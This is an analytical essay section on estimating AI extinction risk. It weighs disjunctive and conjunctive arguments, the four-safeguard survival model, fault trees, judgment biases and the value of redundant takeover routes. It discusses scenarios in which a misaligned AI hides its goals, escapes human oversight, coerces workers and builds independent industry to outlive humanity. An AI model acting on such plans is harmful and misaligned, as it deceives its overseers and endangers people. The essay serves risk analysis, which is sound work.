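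## How much risk do many routes add up to?

According to the redundancy argument, an AI with enough different plans may succeed with one of them, even if each would probably fail. A defender of this argument can therefore accept that an AI building its own industry would face strikes, sabotage and a shortage of chips. The remaining risk depends on how likely each plan is to work and on whether the obstacles that defeat one plan would also defeat the others.

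### Sixteen things that must go right

Nate Soares argued in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) that AGI is more than 90% likely to bring ruin within our lifetimes. He thinks ruin is disjunctive, meaning that any one of many failures would be enough to cause it, so survival requires many things to all go right. He was responding to people who kept telling him that he seemed to expect catastrophe only if events unfolded in a particular way.

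His list has about 16 conditions. Some are about the world. There must be a way to prevent disaster using the kind of AI that developers know how to align, and a leading organisation must know about it and have time to carry it out. Others are about research, since people must spot every lethal problem in advance and do much of the work before they have an AGI to study. The rest are about the organisation that builds the AGI. Its managers must tell real solutions from fake ones under great pressure, and its staff must not split up or leak discoveries to competitors.

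Soares gives no figures for the separate conditions, but it's easy to see why a long list is so effective. If each of 16 independent conditions had an 87% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all of them would be:

0.87^16 ≈ 0.11

Ruin would then be about 89% likely, even though each condition looked likely to be met. But if the conditions all held or failed together, the chance of meeting all 16 would be 87%, and ruin would be only 13% likely. The same individual figures can therefore produce almost any risk of ruin between 13% and 89%, depending on how closely the conditions are linked.

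Soares expects this objection and has himself warned against multiplying long lists of probabilities. He agrees that his conditions are correlated, mainly because they all depend on how competent humanity is, and that success at one can sometimes make up for failure at another. Listing more problems can't push his estimate of survival below the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence. He thinks that chance is small, citing the US government's response to COVID as one reason. So his 90% comes mostly from his low opinion of how people will handle AGI rather than from the length of his list.

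Each of the 16 conditions is a way people could fail to prevent a disaster, and each failure leads to a misaligned AGI that Soares assumes would win. None of them describes how an AI would kill anyone. The commenter titotal complained that Soares treated the AGI's victory as almost certain without stating it as a premise, and pointed out that an AI could do things people didn't want without causing extinction.

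Rob Bensinger, who helped edit the post, replied that human intelligence is poor and that an AI could easily exceed it. Evolution never selected people for their ability to do science, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, surpassed 2,500 years of human thought about the game in about 72 hours. Bensinger calls this a strong hint rather than a proof. It is a better hint about thinking than about industry, because nobody can build and test millions of chip factories the way a program can play millions of games of Go in three days.

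If nanotechnology were impossible, all of Soares's branches would remain, because people could still fail to align an AI in just as many ways. But a misaligned AI might be less likely to win. Every branch depends on the AI winning, so a lower chance of that would reduce the risk from all of them.

### Any one of four safeguards

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turn the structure round. In their model, humanity survives if any one of four safeguards works:

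- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals don't lead them to destroy humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such a goal.

They compare this to tossing four weighted coins, one after another, until one lands heads. Humanity is destroyed only if all four land tails. The calculation is:

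P(destruction) = P(technical plateau fails) × P(cultural plateau fails, if the technical one has) × P(alignment fails, if both plateaus have) × P(oversight fails, if the other three have)

"Destruction" here includes near-extinction and a complete loss of people's ability to direct their own lives, at any time in the next few thousand years. The chance of literal extinction this century would be lower. Cappelen and colleagues work out the result for several imaginary people, who give each safeguard a different chance of working once the earlier ones have failed:

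| Outlook | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist thinks each safeguard is nine times as likely to fail as the strong optimist does, and ends up with a chance of destruction 6,561 times as high. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist is unreasonable because each safeguard faces serious problems. They think the risk is at least 5%. Even if the two plateaus had an 80% chance between them of preventing destruction, alignment and oversight would need more than a 75% chance between them of preventing it when the plateaus fail to bring the risk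 below 5%.

Even the pessimist's figure is well below Soares's 90%. To reach 90% in this model, the four safeguards would each need, on average, less than a 3% chance of working. That sounds far more extreme than giving 16 conditions an 87% chance each, although both produce about the same overall risk. Unlike this model, Soares's list mostly describes what it would take to build an aligned AI and use it well, so it leaves little room for a ban or a stall in research to save people if alignment fails. One reader of his post made roughly this complaint, suggesting that early accidents might prompt a huge effort to avert disaster.

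The coin-toss formula is correct however closely the safeguards are connected, because each figure already assumes that the earlier safeguards have failed. The difficulty is choosing the figures. Oversight's chance of working has to be estimated for a world where AIs are powerful and misaligned, but it's easy to estimate it as if nothing else had gone wrong. Cappelen and colleagues argue that each safeguard's problems are structurally independent of the others'. In the published version of their paper, though, they accept that the problems facing alignment and oversight overlap, because an AI in conflict with people would be harder both to align and to control.

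In *What are the odds?*, a reply, Grossi (2025) shows how much such an overlap could matter. He starts with the moderate optimist, who gives oversight a 50% chance. If half of that chance depends on using aligned AIs to watch other AIs, and alignment has already failed, oversight's chance drops to 25% and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. If another share of oversight's chance depended on a successful ban, the total would be about 10.4%. Grossi has no evidence for dividing oversight into equal shares, so the exact numbers mean little, but he is right that backups are worth less when they fail for the same reasons. This kind of overlap also weakens an AI's backup plans, which makes people safer.

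The philosopher Leonard Dung worries about the opposite error, that anyone who lists ways to survive may miss some and so overestimate the risk. For example, many misaligned AIs might hold one another in check, so that none could destroy humanity even though people controlled none of them. Listing ways humanity could be destroyed instead underestimates the risk if any are missed. Dung proposes using the survival list for an upper bound on the risk and the destruction list for a lower bound.

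In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne agree that their method gives an upper bound and offer to add rival AIs as a fifth safeguard, but they doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much. They compare it to guessing whether a friend will come to a party. You might not think of every reason to stay away, but illness, a better party and a cancelled babysitter cover most of them. People can list those reasons because they have been to many parties, but nobody has experience of surviving a superintelligence. Grossi shows that the answer is sensitive to missing safeguards, since one extra safeguard with a 50% chance would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3.1%, and four would cut it to about 0.4%. The figure is also an upper bound only if the chances given to the listed safeguards aren't too high, which is the mistake Grossi found.

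Cappelen and colleagues deliberately leave out how an AI would destroy humanity. They define an extremely powerful AI as one with whatever abilities it would need to do so. If nanotechnology were impossible and no other method worked, AI would never become extremely powerful in their sense, and the case would count as a technical plateau. The dispute about nanotechnology and robot factories therefore affects only one column of their table, and they give no way to work out by how much.

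### Adding up the routes

To find out how much nanotechnology contributes to the risk, we have to add up the routes to extinction themselves. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

P(at least one works) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the chance that the first route works, p₂ the chance that the second does, and so on. Humanity avoids extinction only if every route fails, so the formula multiplies the chances of failure and subtracts the result from one. Five routes with a 20% chance each give a total of 67%, and 20 such routes give 99%. The intuition that an AI with enough options is bound to succeed rests on this calculation.

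But routes to extinction by AI can't be completely independent, because they all need a dangerous AI to begin with. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, identify six conditions that must all hold before a superintelligence that improved itself could cause a catastrophe:

1. It is possible for an AI to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
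2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Measures to contain it fail.
4. People's attempts to give it safe goals fail.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Barrett and Baum give no probabilities. If each of the six conditions had an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones did, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%. Every route depends on all six, so if any one is false, it makes no difference how many weapons or factories the AI could have used.

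With shared premises, the calculation becomes:

P(extinction) = P(shared premises hold) × P(at least one route works, if they do)

The second factor can't be more than 1, so the total can't exceed the probability of the shared premises, however many routes there are. Ignoring this limit can produce a large error. Suppose the shared premises have a 30% chance of holding and, if they do, each of 20 routes has a 20% chance of working independently of the rest. Each route's overall chance is then 6%. Putting 6% into the formula for independent routes gives a total of 71%, but the correct answer is just under 30%.

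### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. They show how the calculation works and are not estimates of the real risk.

Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that someone builds a capable misaligned AI, that people fail to stop it, and that it would kill everyone once it no longer needed them. These are the shared premises. The AI could become independent of people in three ways: nanotechnology, with a 0.3 chance of working, automated industry, with 0.5, or a coerced workforce that eventually builds its own replacement, with 0.2. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

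1 − (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.72

Without nanotechnology, it is:

1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.60

Multiplying by the probability of the shared premises gives an overall risk of 0.216 with nanotechnology and 0.18 without it. The risk falls by only a sixth because nanotechnology is the sole working route in 12% of cases. In the other cases where nanotechnology works, the AI has another route that also works.

On these figures, the redundancy argument succeeds, since most of the risk remains without nanotechnology. Removing automated industry instead would reduce the risk to 0.132, and halving the chance that the shared premises are true would reduce it to 0.108. Someone who wanted to lower the risk would therefore do better to work on either of those than to prove nanotechnology impossible.

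This calculation assumes that nanotechnology makes no difference once the AI has become independent. But in Yudkowsky's scenario, nanotechnology also hides the preparations and does the killing, so an AI that had it would be harder to stop than one with factories. Suppose, then, that the shared premises hold half the time if nanotechnology works and only a fifth of the time if the AI has to use something else. Nanotechnology works in 30% of cases, and something else works without it in another 42%. The overall risk is:

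(0.3 × 0.5) + (0.42 × 0.2) = 0.234

Without nanotechnology, the risk is 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12. Removing nanotechnology now cuts the risk almost in half, even though the chances of becoming independent haven't changed. The redundancy argument is much weaker if the backups do only one of nanotechnology's jobs.

The example also assumes that the three ways are independent, which is hard to believe. A superintelligence that could design working nanomachines would probably be good at designing robots and chip factories too. To include this, we can return to a fixed 0.3 for the shared premises and suppose that all three ways depend on whether a very capable AI can design complicated, working machines without years of experiments. We also assume a 50% chance that it can.

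| Way to become independent | If AI engineering is powerful | If it is not | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Automated industry | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Coerced workforce | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| At least one of the three | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| At least one, without nanotechnology | 0.86 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

Each route has the same average chance of working as before, but the chance that at least one works has dropped from 0.72 to 0.61. This is because the routes now tend to succeed or fail together, so more of the successes are redundant, and when one route fails, the others are less likely to work as backups.

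Removing nanotechnology also matters less than it did. It lowers the chance of becoming independent only from 0.61 to 0.57, because nanotechnology works only in worlds where AI engineering is powerful, and automated industry usually works in those worlds too. So far, the connection between the routes helps the redundancy argument.

### Deleting a route and learning that it fails

The figure of 0.57 comes from deleting nanotechnology from the table and leaving the other entries unchanged. But if people found out that an AI could not make nanotechnology work, they would also learn something about AI's engineering ability.

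In the example, nanotechnology fails 40% of the time if AI engineering is powerful and always fails if it isn't. The odds were even beforehand, so the chance that AI engineering is powerful, once we know that nanotechnology has failed, is:

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

This is down from 0.5. The chance that one of the other ways works is now:

(0.29 × 0.86) + (0.71 × 0.28) ≈ 0.45

Learning that nanotechnology fails therefore lowers the chance of independence from 0.61 to 0.45, about four times the drop from deleting it. With the shared premises included, the overall risk falls from 0.18 to 0.13. The true fall would probably be larger, because the example keeps the shared premises fixed at 0.3, while an AI that was worse at engineering would also be easier to stop.

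Chess is a simpler example of the same difference. If tournament organisers ban one of a player's favourite openings, her chances of winning fall a little, but nobody has a reason to think she plays worse. If she uses the opening and loses badly, people should also expect her to do worse with other openings.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends looking at Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how the probability of each event depends on others. Researchers can update a network with new evidence, such as a failed attempt at nanotechnology. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed separate rules, called do-calculus, for predicting what happens when someone deliberately changes one part of a system. Deleting a route is a change of this kind, so it doesn't alter the probabilities of the route's causes.

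Whether we should treat nanotechnology as deleted if it is impossible depends on why it is impossible. Suppose the 0.6 chance that nanotechnology works, given powerful AI engineering, is the product of a 0.75 chance that physics allows it and a 0.8 chance that the AI could then build it. If we learned that physics forbids it, we would have no new reason to doubt the AI's abilities, so the chance of independence would be 0.57, as with a deletion. If we learned that physics allows it but the AI still couldn't build it, the chance would be about 0.38. The 0.45 is a weighted average of these two cases, for someone who knows only that nanotechnology has failed.

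If a law of physics ruled out Drexler's machines but didn't affect anything else the AI might build, it would remove one route and leave the risk from the others unchanged. If nanotechnology instead turned out to need decades of experiments, the same slow experiments might delay robots and chip factories, and the estimates for those should then fall too. Discovering that no mind could ever design the machines would be even stronger evidence, because it would show that superintelligence has limits in at least one kind of engineering. If such machines worked only in water, as cells do, that would mostly be a fact about materials and would reveal little about the AI's skill.

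In practice, people might never get such a clear answer from physics. They would more likely see many failed attempts, and a failed attempt doesn't show whether the task is physically impossible or the engineer fell short. The failures so far were also by human chemists, so they are much weaker evidence about AI engineering than the AI's own failure in the example.

### The argument as a tree

Barrett and Baum used a fault tree, a kind of diagram that became well known through a 1975 study of accidents at American nuclear reactors. The disaster goes at the top, and beneath it are the events that could combine to cause it. An "and" step needs everything below it, and an "or" step needs only one thing. For an AI that has to outlive humanity, a tree of the routes to extinction looks like this:

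Everyone dies if all of these happen:

1. Someone builds a very capable AI, **and** it is misaligned.
2. It has a reason to kill people, **or** it doesn't care whether its other activities kill them.
3. People fail to stop it.
4. It becomes independent of people through one of these:
   - molecular nanotechnology, **or**
   - an automated industry, which needs robots **and** energy **and** chips, **or**
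   - a coerced workforce, which needs enough captives to keep the machines running **and**, later, an automated industry to replace them.
5. It reaches everyone, through a deliberate attack **or** by making the planet uninhabitable.

The worked example combined steps 1, 2, 3 and 5 into a single figure of 0.3 and calculated step 4 separately. Nearly all of Soares's 16 conditions are about steps 1 and 3. The safeguards in *AI Survival Stories* also apply mainly to the first three steps, though a technical plateau could include an AI's failure at the last two.

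An AI that didn't care about its own survival could skip step 4, as in RAND's greenhouse gas scenario, so the tree would need a separate branch for it at the top. Jackson and colleagues warn more generally that fault trees work best when engineers can list in advance the ways a machine might fail. Nobody can do that for a superintelligence, so any tree like this one is probably missing branches, including some that would save people.

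The tree is still useful for finding steps that appear more than once. Nanotechnology is listed under step 4, but it would also make steps 3 and 5 easier, so removing it could matter more than the simplest version of the example suggests. An automated industry appears under two of the three ways to become independent. If nanotechnology is impossible, both remaining ways need chip factories that can run without people. If the AI could never build those factories, both ways would fail together, unless it could run on something other than chips, such as living tissue.

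## How can real redundancy be told from a list of weak stories?

Before a tree can show that two routes both need chip factories, somebody has to decide which items on a list are routes, meaning ways for a disaster to happen. Many lists about AI risk instead consist of arguments, which are reasons to believe that a disaster will happen.

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024), compiled for AI Impacts, includes the argument that people will build very competent AIs whose goals conflict with human welfare, and that those AIs will get their way. Another argument is that humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so a more able "species" would dominate humans. Both describe the same danger, capable AIs taking control from people. A third argument, that nobody understands the mechanisms inside modern AI systems, is mostly a reason to expect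 the first. The tenth is expert opinion. The median members of groups such as AI researchers and forecasters often put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment between 0.4% and 5%. These estimates don't describe a way extinction could happen, and the experts may have formed them by hearing the other nine arguments.

A few of the ten arguments describe different events, such as people using AI to invent new weapons. But Grace and Young warn in a footnote that their arguments often don't point to independent scenarios or use independent evidence. Most of the arguments also conclude that people would lose control or that the future would be bad, not that everyone would die.

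Several arguments for the same route can still justify more confidence than one. Suppose someone thinks the odds of an AI takeover are 1 to 9, a 10% chance, and then hears three arguments. Each relies on evidence that is twice as likely if a takeover is coming as if it isn't. If the evidence for each argument is independent, the odds double three times, to 8 to 9, or about 47%. If all three arguments rely on the same evidence, the odds double only once, to 2 to 9, or about 18%.

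Extra arguments can't act as backups the way extra routes can. If one of the three independent arguments turns out to be worthless, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%, even though the other two are as good as before. And if a safeguard blocked this one kind of takeover, it wouldn't matter how many arguments there had been for expecting it.

### What a longer list does to an estimate

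Lists of genuine routes have a different problem, which is that people tend to think an event is more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. *Support Theory* (1994), by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler, explains this by supposing that people judge the probability of a description rather than of the event itself. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula:

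P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

P(A, B) is the judged probability that A is true rather than B, and s is the support for a description, or how strong the evidence for it seems. A more detailed description usually gets more support. For example, "Joe will fly to Miami this year for business or for pleasure" tends to get more than "Joe will fly to Miami this year". If the longer wording raised the support for the trip from 2 to 3, and the support for Joe staying away remained 6, the judged probability of the trip would rise from 25% to 33% without any new information about Joe's plans.

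Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read a short description of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, an ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had a list that also named appendicitis and two other conditions. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. The second group gave the same possibilities, now split into the three added conditions and "none of the above", an average total of 69%. Their average for gastroenteritis was 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

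The higher figure isn't necessarily a mistake, since a doctor who had forgotten about appendicitis would have learned something useful from the longer list. Another of the experiments is harder to excuse. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician estimated the chance of one outcome:

| Outcome | Average estimate |
|---|---|
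| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives between one and ten years | 55% |
| Lives more than ten years | 69% |

Exactly one of these outcomes must happen, so the chances should add up to 100%, but they add up to 164%. The physicians seem to have given too much weight to whichever outcome they were asked about, since they can't have forgotten that a patient might live for another five years.

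People overestimate the chance of a specific possibility when several alternatives are left unnamed, but they don't overestimate everything they are asked about. Redelmeier and colleagues asked one group of medical students for the chance that the man would survive his hospital stay and another group for the chance that he would die. The average answers were 78% and 21%, which add up to almost 100%.

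Other professionals make the same error. *Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) reports that splitting one hypothesis into four equivalent ones more than doubled how likely experienced auditors thought it was. Fox and Birke's *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* (2002) reports that lawyers give higher probabilities to outcomes described in greater detail. More evidence doesn't necessarily fix the problem. Brenner and Koehler describe an experiment in which people estimated the chance that each of five murder suspects was guilty, and their estimates added up to even more when they read stronger evidence against each suspect.

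Someone who hears about nanobots, engineered diseases, robot armies and poisonous gases will probably give a higher chance of extinction than someone asked only whether AI could kill everyone. Some of that increase may be reasonable if they had never considered the gases. But a fifth version of the robot story should raise the estimate very little.

The effect doesn't always appear. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared general descriptions with ones that listed typical or untypical examples, and didn't find the increase that support theory predicts. Karmarkar and Kupor (2022), in *The Unlikelihood Effect*, found a way to reverse it. They told all 376 participants that a person's total chance of catching an infection from a flea bite was 58%, and asked them to mark how likely this seemed on a scale without numbers. The average mark was equivalent to 56 out of 100 when people read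 about one kind of flea, and 61 when they read about seven. When each of the seven kinds came with its own small probability, the average dropped to 48.

In another of their experiments, a medicine caused headaches in 70% of people through one protein. Participants thought headaches were less likely when also told that a second protein caused them in another 0.001%. Karmarkar and Kupor think people come closer to averaging the probabilities of the causes than adding them. Listing ten routes to extinction could therefore push an estimate too high, while adding an honest "about 1%" after each could push it too low.

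Redelmeier and colleagues recommend describing the alternatives in similar detail. Anyone who lists ways an AI could kill everyone should therefore describe in as much detail the ways its plans could fail, including broken robots, suspicious governments and rival AIs.

### Too many steps

Lists can also make a disaster look too unlikely. Yudkowsky uses "multiple-stage fallacy" to mean the mistake of dividing an event into many steps, giving each a moderate probability and multiplying them into a tiny one. His best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had about a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump about a 50% chance of getting through each.

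Yudkowsky thinks several habits make these totals too low. People forget that the probability of each stage should assume success in the earlier ones, and a candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he first looked. They also avoid figures close to 100% and overlook ways of reaching the end without passing through every stage. Small changes to the figures for each stage can greatly change the total. If Trump's chance at each stage had been 80%, the total would have been 26%, and at 90% it would have been 53%.

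One reply is that Trump's victory proves little, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. A more important reply is that some events really do need many things to go right, and naming a fallacy doesn't make them more likely. So a critic should say which figure is too low or which step is unnecessary, not just that there are many steps.

The dispute came up in the discussion of *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, a LessWrong post. One participant rejected a ten-part argument because even if each part were 75% likely to be true, the whole would be only about 5% likely. Another replied by citing Yudkowsky's warning, but added that they had once started checking such estimates and found them more accurate than expected before getting distracted. That was hardly a proper test, but it is a reason not to dismiss every estimate that multiplies many probabilities.

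The AI supply chain shows how badly the method can go wrong. Globaia's map has 109 stages. If an AI had a 95% chance of automating each one, independently of the rest, its chance of automating them all would be:

0.95^109 ≈ 0.004

This is less than half a percent, and it is almost certainly too low for an AI that could already do most of the stages. The same general-purpose robot might handle repairs at dozens of them, and an AI could sometimes avoid a stage, for example by growing quartz crystals in a factory instead of mining high-purity quartz. But treating automation as a single step called "the AI gets good robots" would be equally misleading, because it hides the need for lithography machines and the unwritten knowledge of chip engineers. A reasonable estimate would group the stages by what makes them difficult. It might give one figure for robots that can repair other robots, one for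 making chips and one for producing enough electricity, with each figure conditional on the others having worked.

### A sceptic's list

Richard Hanania, a political commentator, uses a list to argue that AI probably won't destroy humanity. In *AI Doomerism as Science Fiction* he points out that sceptics need to be right about only one thing. If there are ten objections, each with a 20% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is true is:

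1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

He then gives eight objections, with probabilities that he says he made up:

- Intelligence has massive diminishing returns (25%).
- Alignment turns out to be fairly trivial (30%).
- AIs seek power only if someone programs them to (25%).
- AIs are simply benevolent (10%).
- AIs find it useful to negotiate with people and keep them around (10%).
- AIs keep one another in check (10%).
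- AI research stagnates indefinitely (35%).
- "Intelligence" is really a collection of separate abilities (35%).

Together these give an 88% chance that disaster won't happen. Hanania then estimates a 40% chance that nothing could prevent the disaster and a 40% chance that politics would block any solution, which leaves about a 4% chance of a disaster that people could prevent. He still thinks 4% is enough to justify some people working on the problem.

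A reader replied that one could as easily list many ways for AI to kill everyone and conclude that people are almost certainly doomed. Hanania's list has one advantage over such a list, because several of his objections, such as the one about easy alignment, challenge premises that all the routes to extinction share.

But disaster requires all eight objections to be false, so Hanania is also multiplying eight steps, and they aren't independent. He admits that the third may be part of the second, and that the first and last are close. Merging each pair and keeping the higher figure raises the chance of disaster from 12% to about 22%. AI research hasn't stagnated since he wrote, and lowering his figure for stagnation to 5% would by itself raise his original 12% to about 18%. Some of the objections might also be true without saving anyone, since AIs that keep one another in check could still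 fight a war that killed people.

Hanania expects that dividing his objections further would make disaster look even less likely, because he could give each way of solving alignment its own probability. The experiments on doctors suggest a reason to distrust that lower estimate. His figures for the separate methods would probably add up to more than he would give to "alignment works" as a single item, even though listing them separately doesn't make any of them more likely to work.

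AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* lists gaps in the argument for existential risk from AI, but says that a gap is "not necessarily unfillable" and that somebody may already have filled it. A missing step is a good reason not to be confident in the argument, but much weaker evidence that its conclusion is false.

### When every failed scenario has a replacement

*Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak* divides the arguments for disaster into bad ones and weak ones. The bad ones are long lists of claims, most without evidence, such as Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. The weak ones amount to little more than the claim that AI will be powerful and powerful systems can do unpredictable things. The poster still puts the chance of doom at 2–20%, so the complaint is more about how people argue than about whether the danger is real.

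A defender can use each kind of argument to protect the other from criticism. If a critic shows that nanobots won't work, the defender can say they were only an example and that a superintelligence would find something else. If the critic asks what else, the defender can offer a virus, then robots, then something nobody has thought of. No discovery about a particular technology would then lower the defender's estimate of the risk.

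Some defenders recommend something close to this as a way to persuade people. A commenter on the Existential Risk Observatory's reply to RAND suggests asking sceptics how many people an AI could kill at most, then perhaps repeatedly nudging them to improve the plan. That could help someone who has never thought about the question. But the estimate can only go up unless somebody also keeps asking how people would defend themselves.

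Replacing a failed example is perfectly reasonable when the original claim was general. A failure should usually still count for something, though. Suppose someone is 80% confident that a superintelligence would have many ways to kill everyone. If it would, a scenario that a person proposes has a 50% chance of surviving expert criticism, and if it wouldn't, the chance is 10%. After one scenario fails, the person's confidence should fall to:

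(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.69

After three independent failures it should be about 41%. These figures are invented, but if a successful scenario would be evidence for the claim, a failed one must be evidence against it.

A defender of the extinction argument can answer that people are too limited to find a superintelligence's plan, so their scenarios would mostly fail whether or not a good plan existed. But then whether a scenario holds up is weak evidence either way, and the defender could no longer use a plausible story about nanobots or robots to make the danger seem more likely.

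### The stronger player

People who argue that an AI could kill everyone, but don't specify a plan, usually make a comparison with chess. A beginner playing a grandmaster can be sure he will lose without knowing which moves will beat him. If he could predict her moves, he would be as good as she is. On this argument, refuting one plan for killing everyone shows only that the AI would choose another. Grace and Young note that people increasingly lose games to the best AI systems, and ask whether people would also lose to AIs that were as good at navigating the real world.

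In chess, the prediction rests on a great many past games. Players have ratings, which rise and fall with their results, and the usual formula for a player's expected score is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Here d is her rating minus her opponent's. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%. Nobody has comparable records of superintelligences competing with humanity for control of power stations. AIs' results at games and programming are some evidence about how well they plan, but much weaker evidence about how well a plan works when motors break and parts run short.

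The stronger player also needs a position she can win from. Even the best chess program can't checkmate anyone with a lone king, and a perfect player of noughts and crosses can't beat someone who avoids mistakes. An AI that relies on people for electricity starts with a serious handicap, and we can't tell from the chess comparison whether intelligence is enough to overcome it. If nanotechnology is impossible, the AI loses one way of winning that it was supposed to have. It may have another, but we need a reason to think so.

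Killing everyone is also a much more specific result than winning. A grandmaster will beat a beginner, but she may not capture all his pieces, and she has little reason to try. One counterargument Grace and Young list is that more powerful countries often control weaker ones without wiping them out. They also point out that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't clearly come to dominate them.

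The chess comparison therefore best supports the claim that an AI that already has a large industry and no serious handicap would win control. It is a much worse guide to whether an AI with no machines of its own could reach that position, which is the step nanotechnology was supposed to explain.

### Can three cases stand for all of them?

The same disagreement lies behind the dispute over RAND's research on nuclear weapons, diseases and greenhouse gases. The Existential Risk Observatory objected that an advanced AI need not limit itself to those three, and that the researchers were in effect trying to predict the mind of something vastly cleverer than themselves. A reader answered that even a rogue AI would have only a limited set of tools.

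RAND deliberately chose three threats that people already considered among the most likely to cause extinction, which makes them a harder test than three methods picked at random, though they can't prove that no fourth method exists. The obstacles the researchers found may also apply more widely than their verdicts on particular weapons. For example, survivors on remote islands would be a problem for a disease, an army of drones or almost any other weapon that has to reach its victims.

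A useful reply to RAND would name an obstacle and explain how another route avoids it. The Observatory partly did this when it argued that an AI already in control could take as long as it liked to find the last survivors. That gives RAND something specific to examine, unlike the claim that a superintelligence would think of something, which critics could make no matter how many threats RAND had studied.

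### Testing the automated supply chain

Anyone who claims that an AI has a backup should be able to describe at least one alternative from beginning to end, because otherwise nobody can check whether its parts fit together. For the automated supply chain, *AI 2027* explains why people might let an AI build factories, Binder calculates how fast an industry of robots could grow, and Byrnes suggests simpler ways to make chips. These parts may not fit together, because Byrnes's AI can be slow only once everybody else is dead, while the AI in *AI 2027* grows quickly with a great deal of human help. If chip-making is slow, anyone who combines them has to explain either how the AI stays trusted for all that time or how its old chips last long enough.

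The backup also has to cover the five jobs that Turchin identified, and an automated supply chain does far less of this than nanotechnology would:

| Job | What automated industry offers | What could make up the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | Factories are easy to see | People build them willingly, and the AI hides only its goals |
| Sudden killing | Capacity to make weapons, but no weapon that reaches everyone at once | The AI disarms people first and takes its time |
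| Independence from people | Yes, if it includes chips and the last awkward repairs | Nothing, if the AI wants to outlive humanity |
| Fast construction | Doubling in about a year at best, instead of an hour | No rival or government interferes |
| Better computing | More chips of the usual kind | The AI is already capable enough |

Four of the five now depend on how people or rival AIs behave, or on how capable the AI already is. Each of those conditions might hold, but a defender who says that factories are as good as nanobots assumes, without saying so, that they all do.

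Stories that look different may also really be the same one, and a simple test is whether a single discovery would defeat them all. Turchin's AI that takes over one country, the AI in *AI 2027*, the one that keeps captive workers and Byrnes's scavenger get started in four different ways. But they all run on chips, and none could keep going indefinitely without people if robots couldn't keep a chip factory running. The four stories provide some real redundancy at the beginning, because a coup might work where persuasion failed, but almost none against a permanent shortage of chips.

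Finally, defenders should say in advance what would make them lower their estimate, and by roughly how much. This is easier for the automated supply chain than for most scenarios, because people can watch it develop. Cotra and Lee have already named developments that would change their forecasts. Someone else might say they would halve their estimate of extinction before 2060 if no chip factory had run for a month without human help by 2040. Promising only to push back the date wouldn't be enough, because a defender could keep doing that forever. Sceptics should likewise say in advance which achievement by robots would change their minds.
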